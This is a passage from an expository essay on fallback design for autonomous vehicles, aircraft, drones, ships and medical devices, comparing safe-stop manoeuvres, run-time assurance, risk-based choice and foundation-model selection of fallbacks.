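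A California bill, SB 1246, would set standards for remote operators and for local technicians who attend incidents. Before the bill, companies had no duty to help at the scene, according to *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (Conklin, 2026), which the state's association of cities published in support of the bill. Local technicians would relieve the fire crews, but the traffic jam they were sent to clear could delay them.

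Cars could also learn to follow a police officer's gestures. Tandon and colleagues cite a system that recognised traffic controllers' gestures correctly almost 97 per cent of the time, in about 0.6 seconds. Those tests took place in controlled conditions, and smoke or darkness would make the task harder. A car that misread a gesture might drive into the scene it was supposed to leave, so responders would still need a simple way to hold it still and move it by hand.

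## What a common rule can and cannot prescribe

The fallbacks described so far range from braking to circling, and each suits a particular machine and place. To see how much of the design carries over, suppose that a camera-based position estimate becomes unreliable in four different settings:

| | Aircraft taxiing | Aircraft on final approach | Car on a motorway | Multicopter over a crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
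| Safe state | At rest on the pavement | Climbing away, then landing later | At rest on the hard shoulder | At rest on clear ground outside the crowd |
| Time available | 3.5 seconds to the 1.5-metre limit | 16 seconds to the ground | 1.7 seconds to the edge of the lane | About 10 seconds without satellite navigation |
| Information left | Satellite and inertial position | Other landing aids, attitude, airspeed | Lidar, radar, digital map | Height, attitude, perhaps satellite position |
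| Who bears the risk | People aboard and other runway users | People aboard | Occupants and following traffic | People below |
| Response | Slow down or stop | Use other instruments or go around | Follow the lane with other sensors, then pull over | Fly to a landing place chosen beforehand |

The taxiing aircraft from earlier examples is rolling at 5 metres per second with its nose 5 degrees off the line. The aircraft on approach is 60 metres up, flying at 70 metres per second down a 3-degree slope. The car is travelling at 30 metres per second, pointing 1 degree away from its lane's direction, with 0.9 metres to spare on each side. The multicopter, a drone with several rotors, has inertial sensors with the same error as in the taxiing example, so their position estimate is off by 2.5 metres after 10 seconds.

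The taxiing aircraft can brake without a position estimate because it moves only about half a metre sideways while stopping. The car would move 1.3 metres sideways under full braking and cross the lane marking, so it needs another sensor to find its lane even if it is only stopping there. Kröger and Brettin consider the hard shoulder usually the least risky place to stop, but warn that a damaged car heading for it could swerve into the left lane instead.

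On final approach, the camera may be only one of several landing aids. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a fault check from satellite navigation to a neural network that locates known points on the runway, such as its four corners, in camera images. A program finds the aircraft position and orientation that best match those points. If the network misplaces one corner, usually no single position and orientation fits all four well, which reveals the fault. Four corners give eight image coordinates, and the program needs six to work out position and orientation, so only two are left for checking.

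Some faults escape this check because they make the camera data exactly match the view from another position. In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) therefore calculate a protection level, a bound on the position error that holds with a specified probability even if the check has missed a fault. If the bound exceeds the largest tolerable error, the system marks the camera estimate as unavailable and the aircraft relies on other instruments. The bound holds only for the kinds of fault the designers have listed.

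If the other instruments are not good enough either, the aircraft has to go around. Suppose it takes two seconds to react and then accelerates upwards at 1 metre per second squared. It loses about 14 metres before it starts to climb, so a height of 60 metres is enough. The climb depends on attitude and airspeed, which the camera does not measure.

The multicopter can hover, but hovering over a fixed point requires a position estimate. Cutting the motors is a reasonable last resort over empty farmland but would be the worst choice here, because a 2-kilogram drone that falls 40 metres hits the ground at about 100 km/h. European drone operators rate this danger on a ground risk scale. For drones less than a metre across, *Risk Assessment for Autonomous Landing in Urban Environments using Semantic Segmentation* (2024) gives a level of 1 over controlled ground and 7 over a gathering of people,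 or 8 if the pilot cannot see the drone.

### Why the responses differ

The difference between taxiing and final approach is physical. Even if the aircraft, camera and runway are the same, brakes work only once the wheels are on the ground. The multicopter's problem comes from its surroundings, since the same drone with the same fault could land at once in an empty field.

The time left can change the appropriate response within a single manoeuvre. At a height of 300 metres, the approaching aircraft has 82 seconds before reaching the ground, which is enough to compare its instruments. At 20 metres, it has about five seconds and should already have a response prepared.

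A person can help only if they are competent, available and quick enough. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) notes that engineers often doubt whether handing over to a driver is practical, because the car cannot look far enough ahead. If its sensors see 150 metres, a car at 30 metres per second gets five seconds' warning, half the time that UN Regulation 157 normally gives the driver. Ships usually have more time, but their operators may also take much longer to respond. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which taking over an automated inland vessel could take more than 20 seconds, and survey results suggesting that crews of merchant ships may need minutes. Operators also did worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one.

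The consequences of a false alarm also differ. A needless go-around usually uses extra fuel and takes a few more minutes, while needless braking on a motorway can cause a collision. A single false-alarm limit for all four settings would therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others.

Law can rule out a physically possible response, or require one that engineers might not have chosen. According to *Risk Assessment for Autonomous Landing*, the European regulator EASA allows only drones under 250 grams to fly over people, and none over assemblies of people. The draft International Maritime Organization code that Christensen and colleagues worked from requires a ship that leaves its operating limits to enter a predefined fallback and notify its operator, who must be able to override it at any time. It also bars the navigation system from changing the voyage plan without approval. This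 favours short manoeuvres that keep the ship safe until the operator takes over.

### A lift, a spacecraft and an insulin pump

A lift is one of the easiest machines to make fail-safe. Springs apply its brake and electric power holds the brake off, so a power failure stops the lift. Stopping requires no position estimate, and the passengers can usually wait for help, though not if the building is on fire.

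A distant spacecraft has no comparable way to stop. After a serious fault, it typically turns its solar panels towards the Sun, switches off whatever it does not need and waits for instructions. It can wait for days while coasting. But if the fault happens during the engine burn that puts it into orbit around a planet, the mission could fail if it waits, so the spacecraft may have to restart the engine and finish the burn.

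Automated insulin delivery adjusts an insulin pump according to readings from a glucose sensor. If the sensor fails, stopping the pump protects the user from dangerously low glucose for a while. But most users have type 1 diabetes and need a continuous supply of insulin, and several hours without it can lead to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. Continuing at the last automatic rate can be just as dangerous. If the pump was delivering 3 units an hour to correct a high reading and the user normally needs 1, four more hours at that rate would deliver 8 units too many.

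A better fallback is a background rate that the user and their doctor set in advance, with an alarm that prompts the user to measure their glucose by hand. This makes the patient the backup operator, and the patient may be asleep. Outside a hospital, there is often no nurse to respond to the alarm.

### The case for general methods

Different machines need different manoeuvres, but engineers across industries can use the same architecture to decide when each manoeuvre should begin. Hobbs and colleagues list uses of run-time assurance in road vehicles, walking robots, aircraft, spacecraft, robot arms and propulsion. Zheng and colleagues keep the Simplex architecture and change only the safe controller, which might brake, hover, abort the mission or limit the speed.

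Calculating safe sets is equally general. The result depends on road friction for a car and on wind for a drone, but the definition of a safe set is the same. The landing monitor is good evidence that methods can transfer, since Valentin and colleagues took a check designed for satellite signals and applied it to images.

Requirements for coverage and independence also apply everywhere, and they can prohibit an operation outright. If the multicopter cannot reach clear ground after losing its camera, the coverage rule forbids it to fly over the crowd, however good its neural network is.

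This is a strong case for common methods, but the methods need local inputs, such as how much risk a delivery should be allowed to pose to a crowd or what a car may assume about the drivers behind it. If two industries make different assumptions, the same calculation can correctly lead to opposite responses.

### A ladder of fallbacks

Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, go further and propose a common order of responses for different robots. A learned policy and other planners suggest 8 or 16 short sequences of actions, and a second learned model ranks them by progress and risk. A shield without learned parameters rejects any sequence that fails one of eight checks, such as those for collisions, joint limits and stability. If no sequence passes, the robot uses this ladder:

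1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have certified for that robot.
2. Recover, by reversing to the last state in which an acceptable action existed.
3. Replan, with more suggestions over a shorter period.
4. Ask a person to take over by remote control.

One of the eight checks, the shield, makes the first step possible. It accepts an action only if the robot could still brake safely afterwards, much like the check that simulates a backup manoeuvre for the car approaching a wall. Zhong and colleagues assume that engineers have verified the braking manoeuvre for every state in which the robot may operate. The braking distance and the shield are specific to each robot, but the order of the steps in the ladder is the same for every robot.

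They tested the system on simulated manipulation tasks, with 600 runs per version:

| Version | Tasks completed | Runs with a collision | Fallback rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 54% | 18% | 0% |
| With the shield | 55% | 4% | 11% |
| With the shield and learned ranking | 62% | 3% | 8% |

The shield prevented most of the collisions, and the ranking mainly helped the robot finish more tasks. These results are useful for manipulation but are weak evidence for a universal ladder. Zhong and colleagues have not yet tested the system on a real robot or run their planned comparison across kinds of robot.

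A fixed-wing aircraft in flight has no certified stop to perform, so the assumption about braking fails for it. A walking robot may need another step to avoid falling, so freezing mid-stride could be dangerous. On the motorway, the car can brake but may stop somewhere unsafe. Tandon and colleagues trace the same problem in road vehicles to the assumption that less motion means less risk.

A robot that normally stops well can also fail to brake in time. Suppose a 50-kilogram cart moving at 2 metres per second can stop in 1 metre. If it carries another 50 kilograms and its brakes exert the same force, it needs 2 metres. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover unmodelled loads, obstacles that the sensors miss or people who step into the robot's path after the check.

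Engineers could repair the first step by replacing "stop" with "carry out a backup manoeuvre that leads to a safe set", which for an aircraft could be a climb or a turn. The other steps and their order would still cause problems. Reversing is sensible for many robot arms but impossible for an aeroplane and dangerous on a motorway. Asking for help last may waste time that the operator needs, and the draft maritime code requires the ship to notify its operator when the fallback begins. On final approach, switching to another instrument may be better than going around, in which case replanning would come before the backup manoeuvre.

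Reversing does work well for a robot arm, because the arm can usually retrace its path before anything irreversible happens. In *SafeLoop*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor to estimate the probability of a collision or a dropped object and how soon it might happen. When the predicted risk is too high, the robot returns to a recent safe position and asks its policy for another action. Across 24 simulated tasks and three real ones, this cut hazardous cases by roughly 70 per cent without reducing task success.

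### Choosing by estimated risk

Instead of following a fixed order, a system could compare the likely harm of each response and choose the lowest:

expected harm of a response = sum of (probability of each situation × harm of the response in that situation)

*Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles* (Gleirscher, 2017) shows why designers might want this. It combines ten possible causes of danger, such as a sensor fault, low fuel and an inattentive driver. In one general driving situation, these causes produced 7,128 risk states and 51,984 transitions between them. Writing a separate response for each state by hand would be impractical, although Gleirscher reduced the number to 112 by considering only the ways of entering a dangerous state directly.

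The essay *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) reports that software that changes its own behaviour as conditions change rarely uses estimated risk in its decisions.

The estimates are also hard to verify. Suppose the multicopter can either land immediately on a patch of ground that its detector classifies as empty or fly over the crowd to a reserved landing place, and the flight has a 0.5 per cent chance of ending in a crash that injures someone. Flying on is safer if the detector has a 2 per cent chance of missing a person on the patch, but landing immediately is safer if that chance is 0.2 per cent. The right response therefore depends on small probabilities that engineers may not know for that crowd and lighting.

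### Choosing with a foundation model

Some choices depend on what the objects in a scene mean. A small flag on a buoy may warn that divers are in the water, but a system that detects only obstacles would only steer around it. A foundation model, a large model trained on very broad data, may recognise the warning without specific training. Christensen and colleagues had such models choose a ship's fallback from numbered short paths that stayed on the water, with the option of holding position.

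The evaluation used 40 harbour scenes involving diving flags, people overboard, fires and warning signs, and at least 11 people judged the options for each scene. The best model, GPT-5 at low effort, chose an acceptable option in 68 per cent of scenes, compared with 45 per cent for always holding position and 50 per cent for always taking the path furthest to starboard. People did not consider holding position acceptable in more than half of the scenes, which is further evidence against a universal first step.

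The model's advantage is probably overstated, because the researchers picked it as the best of 21 model settings tested on the same 40 scenes. It also took about 16 seconds to answer. In that time, a vessel covers 83 metres at 10 knots, but only 8 metres at the 1 knot the researchers assumed for the fallback. In five trials on the water, the complete system worked with a slower setting that took about 30 seconds, but a person triggered the alarm. These models date from 2025, and current ones may well choose better and faster.

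A system can deal with the delay by slowing down while the model decides. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a drone whose possible recovery paths share their first few steps, so it can start recovering before the language model has chosen where the recovery should end.

A system can also do the slow reasoning before an emergency. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes FORTRESS, a system in which foundation models identify possible landing places and list dangers, such as fire or nearby people, during normal flight. On the researchers' drone, finding landing places took nearly six seconds and listing dangers took between four and 16 seconds. After an alarm, the drone needed only about 1.3 seconds to plan a route that avoided the dangers. However,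 the information gathered earlier can go out of date. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second can reach a landing area 28 metres away in 20 seconds, so the drone has to check the area again before it lands.

FORTRESS identifies dangers by using a text model to measure how closely a description of a place resembles each listed danger. The best text model varied between settings. One averaged 97 per cent accuracy across safe and unsafe descriptions for boats but 73 per cent for a four-legged robot on a building site. Another averaged 72 per cent for boats and 90 per cent for the robot. A general method can therefore need separate testing in each domain. The models that suggested landing places sometimes suggested unsafe ones, such as spots near people or cars.

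### Who checks the chooser

A fallback protects against a learned model's mistakes, but that protection can fail if another learned model chooses the fallback and chooses badly. Zheng and colleagues want foundation models to make proposals that a small, trustworthy program checks. This solves the problem when the program can check everything that matters. For example, if a drone has three landing places and engineers have shown that all three are safe, a poor choice wastes time but does not endanger anyone.

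This answer does not work in cases like the harbour trial, where the candidate paths had already passed a check that they stayed on the water, but some led towards divers or a fire. The checking program could not reject those paths because it could not recognise the danger, which was why the trial used a foundation model. In such cases the model performs a safety function, and engineers need evidence that it does so reliably. To support a limit of 1 per cent on unacceptable choices, they would need 299 acceptable ones in a row, as with the injected faults. The best model in the harbour trial made 13 unacceptable choices in 40.
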